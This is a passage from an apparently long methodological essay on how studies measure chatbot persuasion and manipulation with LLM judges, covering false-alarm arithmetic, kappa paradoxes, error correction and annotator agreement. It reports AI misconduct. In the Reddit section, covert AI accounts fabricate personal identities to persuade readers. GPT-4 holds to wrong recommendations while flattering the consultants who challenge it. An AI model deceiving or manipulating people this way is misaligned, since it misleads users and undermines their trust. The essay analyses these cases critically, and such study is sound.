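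The researchers interpret this with the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory from the 1980s that people sometimes change their minds by weighing arguments and sometimes by responding to simpler cues, such as how a message makes them feel. On this view, Reddit users rely more on cues and chatbots more on arguments, which might help explain why chatbots persuade people so well in experiments. The difference might also just reflect that the chatbots were answering questions while the Reddit users were chatting.

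The judge labelled chatbot replies at temperature 0, which keeps its output nearly constant, and human comments at temperature 1, which lets it vary. The researchers reasonably chose the setting that gave the best results on each kind of text. But the judge's accuracy was only 73.3% on human comments, against 98.1% on the replies. Its precision on human comments was 60.8%, similar to its precision on the replies. The true human rate is higher than 63.4% if the judge often found no technique in comments where the experts saw one, and lower if it often found techniques where the experts saw none. We can't tell from the two scores which error was more common. A fair comparison would use one setting for both kinds of text, or correct each rate for the judge's errors.

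Length probably matters more, because a chatbot's reply often runs to several paragraphs, while a popular Reddit comment may be a single joke. Suppose that every sentence, whoever wrote it, had a 10% chance of being labeled as a persuasion technique. A three-sentence comment would have a 27% chance of containing at least one technique, and a twenty-sentence reply would have an 88% chance. The reply would look far more persuasive even though each of its sentences was no more likely to be labeled.

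Choosing comments by upvotes also makes the human sample unusual, and the chatbots' replies had no such filter. Poungpeth and colleagues chose popular comments because other readers had found them relevant or impressive. But Reddit users also upvote comments that are funny or angry, or that they agree with, especially on a politics forum. That could raise the human rate for appeals to negative emotion and lower it for careful reasoning.

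The people and the chatbots were also responding to different prompts. In one of the politics posts, commenters were reacting to a news headline about demands for Jared Kushner to resign over the handling of COVID-19 testing. The chatbots were asked whether Kushner had really abandoned a national testing plan for political advantage. Such a question calls for evidence and reasoning more than an angry headline does, since the headline invites people to vent.

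The comparison shows that the scheme can leave a text unlabelled, as it did for more than a third of the comments. But to find out whether chatbots persuade more than people, researchers would have to ask people the same one-sentence questions and get answers of similar length.

### Do the labels respond to an attempt to persuade?

A known-groups test gives a clearer answer about Logical Appeal when it sets models that were told to persuade beside models that were only asked to explain something simply:

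| Texts | Share containing Logical Appeal |
|---|---|
| Popular Reddit comments | 22.6% |
| Chatbots on all topics, plain prompt | 68.9% |
| Chatbots on politics, plain prompt | 75.9% |
| Chatbots on all topics, told to persuade | 77.4% |
| Chatbots on marketing, plain prompt | 78.0% |
| Chatbots on requests for simple explanations, plain prompt | 82.0% |

The models giving simple explanations earned the label slightly more often than the models under orders to convince the user that they were right.

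This comparison is a little unfair to the scheme because the 77.4% includes the mental health questions, where the chatbots comfort people more and reason less. The rate of Logical Appeal for mental health under the plain prompt was about 40%, assuming the four forums contributed equal numbers of replies. A fairer test compares all the topics under both prompts, and Logical Appeal rises by about eight and a half points in that comparison. The limit of three labels may have kept it from rising further.

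Changing the topic from mental health to simple explanations raises the rate of Logical Appeal by roughly 42 points, about five times as much as telling the models to be persuasive does. The label therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the question calls for reasoning.

Evidence-based Persuasion has a similar problem. The scheme recorded it 11.8 points more often when the simulated users asked factual questions, even though the chatbots were giving those users the facts they wanted.

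A shorter list of more suspicious techniques can do better on this test. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues and found them in 30.3% of replies from a model they had explicitly steered towards manipulation, and in 8.8% of replies without that explicit steering.

### Differences worth measuring

The total may be uninformative, but the individual techniques vary in ways that make sense and that random labelling wouldn't produce. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies to mental health questions, compared with 19.6% overall. Compliments became 16.4 points more common when users told stories about themselves.

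The five models also had recognizable styles. Compared with the average for all five, Claude Sonnet 4 used Logical Appeal 9.2 points more often and Evidence-based Persuasion 8.0 points more often. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 points more often and affirmed the user 7.3 points more often. GPT-5 relied more on Framing. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that these tendencies depend on how companies train their models, and that someone seeking mental health support would get considerably more emotional validation from Qwen3 than from Claude Sonnet 4. They worry that heavy validation could reinforce harmful beliefs or keep people from seeking professional help.

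That is a reasonable concern whether or not validation counts as persuasion. Comparisons between models are also more reliable than the total, because a judge that gives out too many labels will inflate every model's rate. But these comparisons assume that the judge makes similar mistakes with each model, which is least certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was labelling its own replies.

Poungpeth and colleagues caution in their discussion that a message can use a persuasion technique without being persuasive. A count of techniques is useful when read this way. In their abstract, however, they claim that LLMs "spontaneously persuade the user in virtually all conversations". The users were simulated, so nobody's beliefs could change, and the evidence supports only the more modest statement in the discussion.

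### Covert persuaders on Reddit

The purpose behind a text is much clearer in a set of AI comments from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. For each post, their system generated sixteen replies, ran them through a tournament judged by an LLM, and published the winner. Some replies used guesses about the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users were outraged, Reddit banned the accounts, and the moderators released the comments.

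In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments and found claims to authority in nearly all of them. About 74.8% referred to outside sources, such as laws or research, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. Formal credentials were rare, at 3.9%. Most comments (93.3%) disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 72.6% also conceded something.

These comments were certainly meant to persuade, but not every label applied to them is a sign of persuasion. Citing a law or a study counts as a claim to authority, yet a good encyclopaedia entry would do this constantly. The forum exists for disagreement, so the 93.3% figure isn't surprising.

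The best evidence that the labels can distinguish texts is a comparison with human comments. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier research on the same forum, in which most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The AI comments were very unusual by that standard. But the human figures come from other samples and papers, so differences in the posts or the labelling could account for part of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed say that comparing AI and human comments from the same threads remains a priority.

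Appeals to personal experience are different because a language model has none. The AI behind one of the covert accounts made up a job in tech and encounters with construction workers who, it wrote, understood social issues better than most political analysts. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed some identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. An honest explanation doesn't need a made-up identity, so this label is strong evidence of deception once a researcher also knows that an AI wrote the text. Readers on the forum had no way to detect the deception.

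A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned the labels, and the researchers checked some more thoroughly than others. They relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme on the same kind of text for authority and disagreement. They reviewed a hundred cases for claims of identity and found no systematic errors.

They took the most care with eight cognitive biases, such as judging how common something is from one vivid case. In the first round, two annotators reviewed 400 of the model's labels and found recurring mistakes. For instance, the model had marked comments that only described someone else's bias and labeled cautious claims as overconfident.

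Jaidka and Ahmed then added rules that emotional language accompanying a sound argument does not count as a bias, and neither does one-sided advocacy on its own. With these rules, the model agreed with one annotator 94.7% of the time and with the other 96.0%. They warn that these figures are an upper bound, because they had used the same 400 cases to improve the rules.

Rates for the eight biases ranged from 1.4% to 43.8%, far below the saturated rates of the authority labels. The exclusions may not explain all of this difference, since different concepts naturally have different rates, but they are still a good model for persuasion schemes. A comparable rule for Logical Appeal might exclude reasoning that only explains how an accepted fact comes about. A judge following the worked example about nicotine would count such reasoning.

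### When defending an answer counts as a tactic

Researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick coined the term "persuasion bombing" for what GPT-4 did when management consultants questioned its advice. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study involved 244 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Walsh's account from MIT's business school, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, concentrates on 72 who tried to check the model's output. They were asked to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies under Aristotle's headings of ethos (credibility), logos (logic) and pathos (emotion).

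When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics supporting it. If the consultant kept pushing, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent. After further challenges, they combined appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Walsh reports that GPT-4's original conclusion stayed the same throughout, even when it was wrong.

The three headings are so broad that almost any helpful reply to a challenge would fall under at least one. Showing calculations counted as an appeal to credibility, comparing the brands' data as an appeal to logic, and telling a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" as an appeal to emotion. The summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, an article on the same research, adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested, which could overwhelm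 someone. But a consultant who asks how GPT-4 arrived at a figure presumably wants to see the calculation, and supplying it is part of an assistant's job.

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects to the study. He isn't sure the business task has a correct answer, and says that as a student he might also defend his approach against a professor's expert judgment. He thinks GPT-4 was imitating how people respond when told to validate their answer, as its makers designed it to do. He also points out that the model dates from 2023, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

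Downes is right that defending an answer isn't a trick, since someone with a sound recommendation should give more evidence for it when a colleague has doubts. But besides counting tactics, the researchers followed the same conversations over time and saw GPT-4 change its approach as the consultants resisted, while its conclusion stayed the same. A textbook can explain a subject without flattering readers who disagree. This persistent steering is better evidence of an attempt to influence someone than any single reply could be.

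The consultants most needed to know whether their objections were correct. A good analyst keeps a sound recommendation under pressure and abandons a bad one, and may cite plenty of statistics in either case. One tactic the researchers describe is apologizing for an error while treating it as minor. This is honest if the error is minor, but it misleads the consultant if correcting the error would change which brand comes out ahead. Anyone can check that by redoing the calculation.

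Questions with known answers make such checks much easier. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and told the model to argue sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. With transcripts like these, a researcher can see whether a technique appears equally often in defence of true and false answers. Nobody can do this for the clothing brands without first agreeing on the best investment.

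## The arithmetic of very common and very rare labels

In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, at least one of 40 techniques appeared in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, while the judge found no threats from the chatbots. When labels are this common or this rare, small error rates can add up to large totals, and two standard measures of agreement can give opposite results for the same labels.

### Forty chances of a false alarm

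Suppose a judge is fairly careful. When a text contains no persuasion technique, the judge has only a 5% chance of wrongly marking any particular one. With a list of 40 techniques, though, the text has to escape 40 times. If the errors are independent, the chance that it does is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.13, so the judge flags 87% of the texts that contain no technique. In general, for *k* techniques with a false-alarm rate of *f* each:

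> share of technique-free texts flagged = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| False-alarm rate per technique (illustrative) | List of 8 techniques | List of 40 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 87% |
| 2% | 15% | 55% |
| 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

To flag only 5% of technique-free texts when checking for 40 techniques, the judge could wrongly label each technique in only about one text in 780. Counting whole conversations makes this worse. If the judge wrongly labels each technique in 2% of replies, it has 120 chances to make a mistake in a three-reply conversation, and it flags 91% of technique-free conversations.

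Real errors aren't independent, because a long, warm answer may get several false labels and a curt one none. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 9% per technique for half the texts and 1% for the rest. The average is still 5%, but the judge flags 65% of the texts instead of 87%. If the false labels always occurred together, it would flag only 5%.

Dependence between errors can also raise the total. A judge that gives exactly one label to every technique-free text flags all of them, even though it wrongly marks the average technique in only 2.5% of texts. Independent errors at that rate would flag 64%. This may be relevant to the audit, because asking its judge to look for up to three prominent techniques could have encouraged it to find at least one.

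The limit of three labels per text reduces the rates for individual techniques, but it can't reduce the share of texts flagged, since a text that loses its fourth and fifth labels still has three. In the example with independent errors at 5%, dropping the extra labels would lower the average rate per technique to about 4.5%.

A 5% false-alarm rate for each technique would still flag well under 99.96% of replies. A few common labels probably account for most of the flagged replies. The audit found Logical Appeal in 68.9% of replies, Framing in 34.3% and Encouragement in 19.6%. If these labels were independent, at least one of them would appear in 84% of replies, leaving the other 37 techniques to cover the rest.

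### Agreement when almost every answer is yes

Imagine two people labelling 100 replies. They both find persuasion in 98 and disagree about the other two, with each of them saying yes to one. They agree 98% of the time, but their kappa is about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. Each of them said yes 99 times, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, of the replies:

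> kappa = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ −0.01

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares several statistics meant to avoid it. One is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It equals twice the observed agreement minus 1, which amounts to assuming that chance agreement is always one half. Another is Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items that the raters label yes. This is never more than one half and shrinks as a label becomes very common, whereas chance agreement in kappa grows.

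| Illustrative labels for 100 replies | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 both yes, 2 split | 98% | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 98 both yes, 1 split, 1 both no | 99% | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 49 both yes, 2 split, 49 both no | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The top two rows differ by a single label, yet kappa rises from −0.01 to 0.66. With so few negative labels, kappa depends almost entirely on one or two replies. It also doesn't show that the raters agreed about nearly everything.

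PABAK and AC1 are much steadier, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, emphasize the advantages of AC1 for data like these. But if two people never read the replies and each say yes to a random 99% of them, their expected PABAK is 0.96 and expected AC1 is 0.98, the same as in the top row. High scores on these measures therefore can't show that the raters can recognize a reply without persuasion.

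*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with two vets who examined dogs' eyes to judge whether the dogs were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers rearranged the data to contain about as many agreed failures as agreed passes, kappa rose to 0.77 while agreement stayed at 88%.

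A common label does not explain every low kappa. Nearly all the right eyes passed too, yet kappa was 0.91 because both vets failed the same six. For the left eyes, they agreed on only one failure. Kowalska and colleagues recommend supplementing kappa with PABAK and a separate agreement figure for each answer. For the left eyes, agreement was 94% for passes and 22% for failures. In the example with 98 shared yeses, agreement on "no" is zero.

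The choice of statistic can also change which label looks least reliable. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of AI and radiologists' findings on chest X-rays, fractures had the lowest agreement by kappa, but pneumonia had the lowest by PABAK and AC1. The paper cautions that PABAK removes the effects of prevalence, which can themselves be informative.

Percentage agreement has the same weakness as PABAK. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to label spoken conversations with a chatbot, and it found reframing, or recasting the user's point, in 98% of them. On 19 test transcripts, the judge agreed with human labels 92.1% of the time, averaged over everything it labelled. But if reframing really is that common, a judge that always marked it present would be correct on that label 98% of the time, and there would be about a 68% chance that all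 19 conversations in a random sample contained it. The 68% is only a rough guide because the researchers chose their transcripts to cover different conditions and outcomes, but a sample this small provides very little evidence about false alarms for such a common label.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the rate it reports. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual method in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges by adding up the two sources of positive labels, which are real cases that the judge catches and false alarms among the rest:

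> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge finds persuasion in 90% of replies and has a sensitivity of 0.95. The true rate then depends on its specificity:

| Specificity (illustrative) | Corrected true rate |
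|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.15 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0% |

A judge with a specificity of 0.5 is poor, but correcting for its errors hardly changes the result. At 0.1, false alarms could account for every label. The correction becomes unstable as its denominator approaches zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction also assumes the judge flags real cases more often than other cases.

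By the same equation, the audit's 99.96% is a weighted average of how often the judge flags persuasive replies and how often it flags the rest, so at least one of those rates must be 99.96% or higher. If the judge flags every persuasive reply, the true rate stays above 96% unless specificity is below 1%. The audit's total could therefore be badly wrong only if the judge flags practically every ordinary explanation, as it would if it followed its worked example about nicotine patches.

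Researchers can estimate specificity only from texts without persuasion, and the audit's expert-labelled sample had at most one such text. Measuring a specificity of about 0.5 to within ten percentage points takes roughly 96 technique-free replies. If 98% of replies contained a technique, researchers would have to label about 4,800 random replies to find 96 without one.

They could instead add texts chosen because they contain no persuasion, but then they have to assume that the judge errs as often on those texts as on chatbot replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made a similar assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those figures to correct its results on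 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so they describe the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

Plain chatbot explanations would make better negative examples of persuasion than encyclopaedia entries, because they resemble the replies under study. People would also have to label the examples using a definition of persuasion that excludes ordinary explanation, because the correction treats human labels as the truth.

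### Recent guidance on reporting corrected rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction, with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about the judge as well as the sample. The paper shows that raw rates can be too high or too low. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports too high a rate when the true rate is below 75% and too low a rate when it is above. A judge can therefore overstate how often a rare technique occurs and understate how often a common one does.

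They suggest starting with a pilot of perhaps ten human-labelled examples of each kind, then using the judge's error rates to decide how many more of each to collect. When the observed rate is high, they usually need more positive examples, since false alarms matter less if few texts are negative. But when a label applies to almost every text, researchers may not find even ten negative examples for the pilot.

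Sometimes it's better to use the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues compared seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven judges gave a corrected rate more precise than the one obtained by having people label the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. A judge did better on an easier benchmark. For a saturated persuasion label, a random sample labelled by people would give the overall rate without an estimate of specificity.

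Comparing models is riskier than estimating one rate, because the judge's error rates can differ between models. Suppose 60% of the replies from each of two chatbots contain persuasion, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. If its specificity is 0.5 for one chatbot and 0.3 for the other, the measured rates will be 77% and 85%, even though the true rates are equal.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's labels reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 scored 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

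The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. When J is 0.05, as in the last row of the table above, an error in the numerator becomes 20 times larger. Fiedler advises researchers to report sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and to check whether J differs between the models they compare. If J is low or varies a lot, they should weaken their claims rather than just choose the correction that gives the best result.

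Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, also recommend choosing a judge by J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Ordinary accuracy is misleading for saturated labels. If 98% of texts are positive, a judge that labels every text positive has an accuracy of 98%, but its balanced accuracy is 50% and its J is zero.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts from human labels of each model's own answers and relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, at about 15 points. Lee and colleagues show that related methods can be biased if real cases are more common in the human-labelled sample than in the full data. The Rogan–Gladen correction is not biased by that difference, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

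### Three replies to compare with 7,654

Even if every label were correct, a label that applies to nearly every reply would be almost useless for finding out whether persuasion techniques change beliefs. A researcher would compare people who read replies with a technique to people who read replies without one. If *p* is the share of replies with the label and belief change varies equally in both groups, the number of replies needed for a given precision is proportional to 1 / [*p*(1 − *p*)], which is smallest when the groups are the same size.

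| Share of replies with the label | Replies needed, relative to an even split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 68.9% (Logical Appeal in the audit) | 1.2 |
| 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 25 |
| 99.96% (any technique in the audit) | about 640 |

If 400 replies, half of them labelled, were enough to detect some effect, a study with the audit's total rate would need about 255,000. The audit's 7,657 replies would give as precise an estimate of the difference as 12 replies split six and six. Anything unusual about the three unlabelled replies, for example if they were all very short, could easily determine the result.

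In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) suspected this kind of ceiling effect in a shopping experiment where chatbots described nearly every sponsored book enthusiastically. Logical Appeal, however, varies enough for researchers to test whether it matters, whatever it measures.

### Labels that almost never apply

When a label is very rare, even a good judge can be wrong most of the times it applies that label. Suppose 1% of replies contain a threat, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 replies, it catches 90 of the 100 threats but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless replies. Only 90 of its 585 labels are correct, a precision of 15%, and it reports a threat rate of nearly 6% instead of 1%.

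| Specificity (illustrative) | False alarms | Precision | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 495 | 15% | 5.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 48% | 1.9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90% | 1.0% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the true 1% only if the researcher knew the judge's specificity very accurately. If the specificity were 95% but the researcher believed it was 96%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. If the researcher believed it was 94%, the corrected rate would be below zero. Samples of the usual size are too small to estimate specificity this precisely. For example, GPT-5.4's 91 correct answers out of 94 are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

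To reduce false alarms, Salvi and colleagues counted a technique only if all three LLM judges found it. This rule excludes a real case if even one judge misses it. It also reduces false alarms much less if the judges make the same mistakes than if their errors are independent.

The researchers tested these labels on 75 book descriptions. For Social Proof, the judges' precision against the human labels was 0.75, based on only four labels, three of them correct. A single different decision would have changed the score considerably.

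One label in their scheme, Negative Fabrication, covers provably false criticism of a book, such as describing a highly rated one as having "mixed reviews". Neither the two human annotators nor the three LLMs found a single case among the 75 descriptions. Observed agreement and chance agreement were both 100%, so kappa came to zero divided by zero. The researchers reported kappa as undefined, but they reported Krippendorff's alpha as 1.00 because everyone had agreed. They also reported a correlation of 0 between the LLMs' labels and the humans', because neither set varied.

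Counting that zero lowers the average correlation from 0.89 for the ten techniques that could be tested to 0.81 for all 11. None of these scores shows whether the judges would recognize a fabricated criticism. Salvi and colleagues kept the label because the concept matters, but they advise caution about its rate in the full data. If the 75 descriptions were a random sample, fabricated criticism could still occur in up to about 4% of all descriptions.

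An LLM judge's report of zero is harder to interpret, because a judge that missed every failure would also report zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined LLM judges of AI agents that handle transactions, and estimated that the judges caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The paper argues that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

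The paper also warns against putting its one-in-five figure directly into the Rogan–Gladen formula, because that figure counts patterns of failure while the reported rate counts turns. In persuasion studies, too, how often a judge detects threats is a different quantity from how often it flags a reply that contains any of 40 techniques, so each rate needs its own correction.

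## Reliability studies: do human annotators and AI judges agree?

Correcting a judge's errors only works if the human labels are accurate enough to treat as the truth. People agree very well about some features of a text, such as whether a chatbot apologized, but hardly better than chance about which of two arguments is more persuasive. LLM judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but when people disagree, this is little evidence that the judge is accurate.

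### How well people agree

Many propaganda detectors were trained on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a collection of news articles that Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues released in 2019. Annotators marked every phrase that used one of 18 techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites the corpus's agreement scores, which use a measure called gamma. Like kappa, gamma corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement. It suits tasks where annotators choose which passages to mark, because it gives partial credit when their passages overlap.

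Before the annotators discussed their work, their agreement on which phrases were propaganda was only 0.30 to 0.34. It fell to 0.24 to 0.28 when a match also required the same technique. The small drop suggests that they disagreed mainly about which phrases were propaganda, and less about which technique each phrase used.

The annotators and a third person then consolidated the labels by comparing their work and settling on a final version. Agreement rose to 0.42–0.76 for phrases and 0.39–0.74 for phrases with techniques. Consolidation catches mistakes, such as a phrase that one person overlooked, and gives developers a single set of labels for training a detector. But the higher scores don't show that two new annotators would agree, because the final labels came from a discussion among the original ones, in which a confident annotator may have persuaded the others.

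People agree much better about whole articles. Jose and colleagues asked three experts to read 200 articles by the model Llama 3.1, and the experts' alpha for whether an article was propaganda was 0.83. Llama was instructed either to write propaganda or to avoid it, which probably made the two kinds of article easier to tell apart than they are in real news. The experts also agreed well on four techniques, including flag-waving and loaded language, but less well on exaggeration and "doubt" (questioning someone's credibility). The researchers dropped doubt from their analysis because their detector matched the experts so poorly on it.

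Judging which of two arguments is more persuasive is harder still. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, showed 288 online participants pairs of AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each participant judged ten pairs from a pool of 50. Two people who judged the same pair chose the same argument 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips, and alpha was 0.118. Agreement this low means that the average participant sided with the majority at most about two-thirds of the time.

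### Separating rational persuasion from manipulation

Many safety researchers care most about the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. *SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 1,887 short comments from r/ChangeMyView, 1,165 labelled as rational persuasion and 722 as manipulation. Its scheme lists four rational techniques, including logical appeals and personal stories, and six manipulative ones, including appeals to negative emotion and to authority.

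Two of the researchers labelled the comments. They began with six rounds of 50, discussing their disagreements for one to three hours after each round. In the last two rounds they agreed on 85% to 89% of comments, with a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. That is good agreement for such a subtle distinction, but it comes from 100 comments and two people who had spent many hours aligning their views. They then divided the other 1,700 comments between them, so only one person labelled each. They assigned the technique labels at similar rates, but they might still have labelled the same comment differently.

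The dataset also can't show whether people can tell persuasion from ordinary explanation. Kong and colleagues first used two GPT models to remove comments that didn't seem persuasive, and the annotators excluded about 110 more that weren't persuasion or were hard to interpret. The kappa therefore measures agreement about which kind of persuasion a comment contains. A plain account of how nicotine patches work would have been either labeled rational persuasion or excluded.

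The filtering step also shows roughly how often these older models mislabelled comments. Kong and colleagues chose 1,100 comments that the models had flagged as potential manipulation and 900 flagged as rational persuasion. The annotators found only 722 manipulative comments in total, so they must have rejected at least a third of the models' manipulation labels.

The researchers then tested three other models on the finished dataset. GPT-4.1 did best, with an accuracy of 74.9% when its instructions included a few labelled examples. It scored 72.3% when asked to think step by step without the examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 73.0%, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached 69.8%. Answering "rational persuasion" every time would have scored 61.7%.

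GPT-4.1's best scores imply a kappa of about 0.48 with the human labels, well below the 0.69 to 0.71 between the two annotators. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which had definitions and a few examples, while the annotators had hours of discussion. Newer models may do better. Still, if a researcher used GPT-4.1 to count manipulative comments, about a third of its manipulation labels would be wrong by the annotators' standard.

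### Google DeepMind's validation of its manipulation judge

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested their judge on both easy and difficult cases. The judge looks for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and its scores on the two sets were very different:

| | Clear cases | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Clear examples with and without each cue | Up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged |
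| Human labels | Two to five outside experts | Two people using written definitions and examples |
| Accuracy | 0.948 | 0.573 |
| Precision | 0.928 | 0.699 |

How the replies were selected probably explains most of the gap. The clear set included replies that obviously contained no cue, and correctly rejecting them raised the judge's score. The challenge set had no such replies, because an earlier judge had already flagged everything in it. University professors labelled the clear set and laypeople labelled the challenge set, so some of the drop may also reflect the difference in labellers.

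Neither set quite matches real use. In the DeepMind experiments, the judge classified every reply on public policy and flagged only a minority. Most replies were probably easy to reject, so the judge's overall accuracy should be closer to the figure for clear cases. But the reported rate of manipulation is based on the flagged replies, which are much more like the challenge set. The precision of 0.699 is a better guide for those replies, and it means that the human labellers disagreed with about three in ten of the judge's positive labels. However, an earlier version of the judge selected the sample behind that figure.

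The judge also missed cues. If the two challenge-set scores pool all eight cues, people saw a cue the judge didn't in at least 18% of cases. Because the errors go in both directions, they may partly cancel out in the total rate, but they would still make it harder to tell which cues change people's minds.

Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations in which the model was instructed to help someone reach a decision, with no side to argue for. The judge found a manipulative cue in only 1.9% of those replies, so its false alarm rate on ordinary, helpful replies was at most 1.9%. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, though simulated users may bring out fewer borderline replies than real people do.

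Domain experts labelled a small number of replies from the challenge set. Their alpha was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the judge has learned to identify the cues more consistently, if more conservatively, than laypeople do. They may be right, in which case the accuracy of 0.573 underestimates the judge, because it was measured against the laypeople's labels.

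But an alpha of 0.15 is close to chance, and with so few replies the difference between the two scores could be luck. Alpha, like kappa, can also be low because nearly every reply in a sample has the same label. It would help to know how well the experts agree with one another on the same replies. If they also disagree, the definitions probably need work, but if they agree closely, the judge is missing something that experts can see.

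### Drawing finer or coarser distinctions

Agreement also depends on how many categories a scheme has and how similar they are. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models questions and had a scripted user challenge each answer with a remark such as "That's completely false." This produced 32,340 replies, which an LLM judge labelled by whether the model had maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

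Two experts who sorted 100 replies into these four categories had a kappa of 0.54, and the judge's kappa with one of them was 0.52 on 320 replies. Most of the disagreement was over how much a model had changed its claim. Suppose a model first says that a medicine is safe and then, after a challenge, says it's safe for most people. One annotator might call this the same claim and another a softer one. When the researchers merged the four categories into two, keeping the claim and dropping it, kappa rose to 0.67 both between the two experts and between the judge and a human.

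The broader categories are more reliable, but they don't separate softening a claim from keeping it, and that distinction may matter. The judge found that the model had softened its claim in 18.4% of replies, and the merged scheme counts all of these as keeping it. That works for studying whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, but it's less useful for studying whether the model becomes vaguer each time someone objects.

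The study also shows why an AI judge can't replace a human just because its kappa is similar to a human's. With four categories, the judge agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other. But when the two people chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% when there were two categories. The four-category judge was evidently making mistakes on cases that people found clear, and the overall kappa didn't reflect this.

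Explicit apologies were the easiest feature to label, presumably because an apology usually contains a word like "sorry". Kappa was 0.91 between two people and 0.94 between the AI judge and a human. But 58.7% of the replies with an apology kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those without one, so counting apologies would not measure how often models give in, even though the labels are very reliable.

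### When models agree with one another

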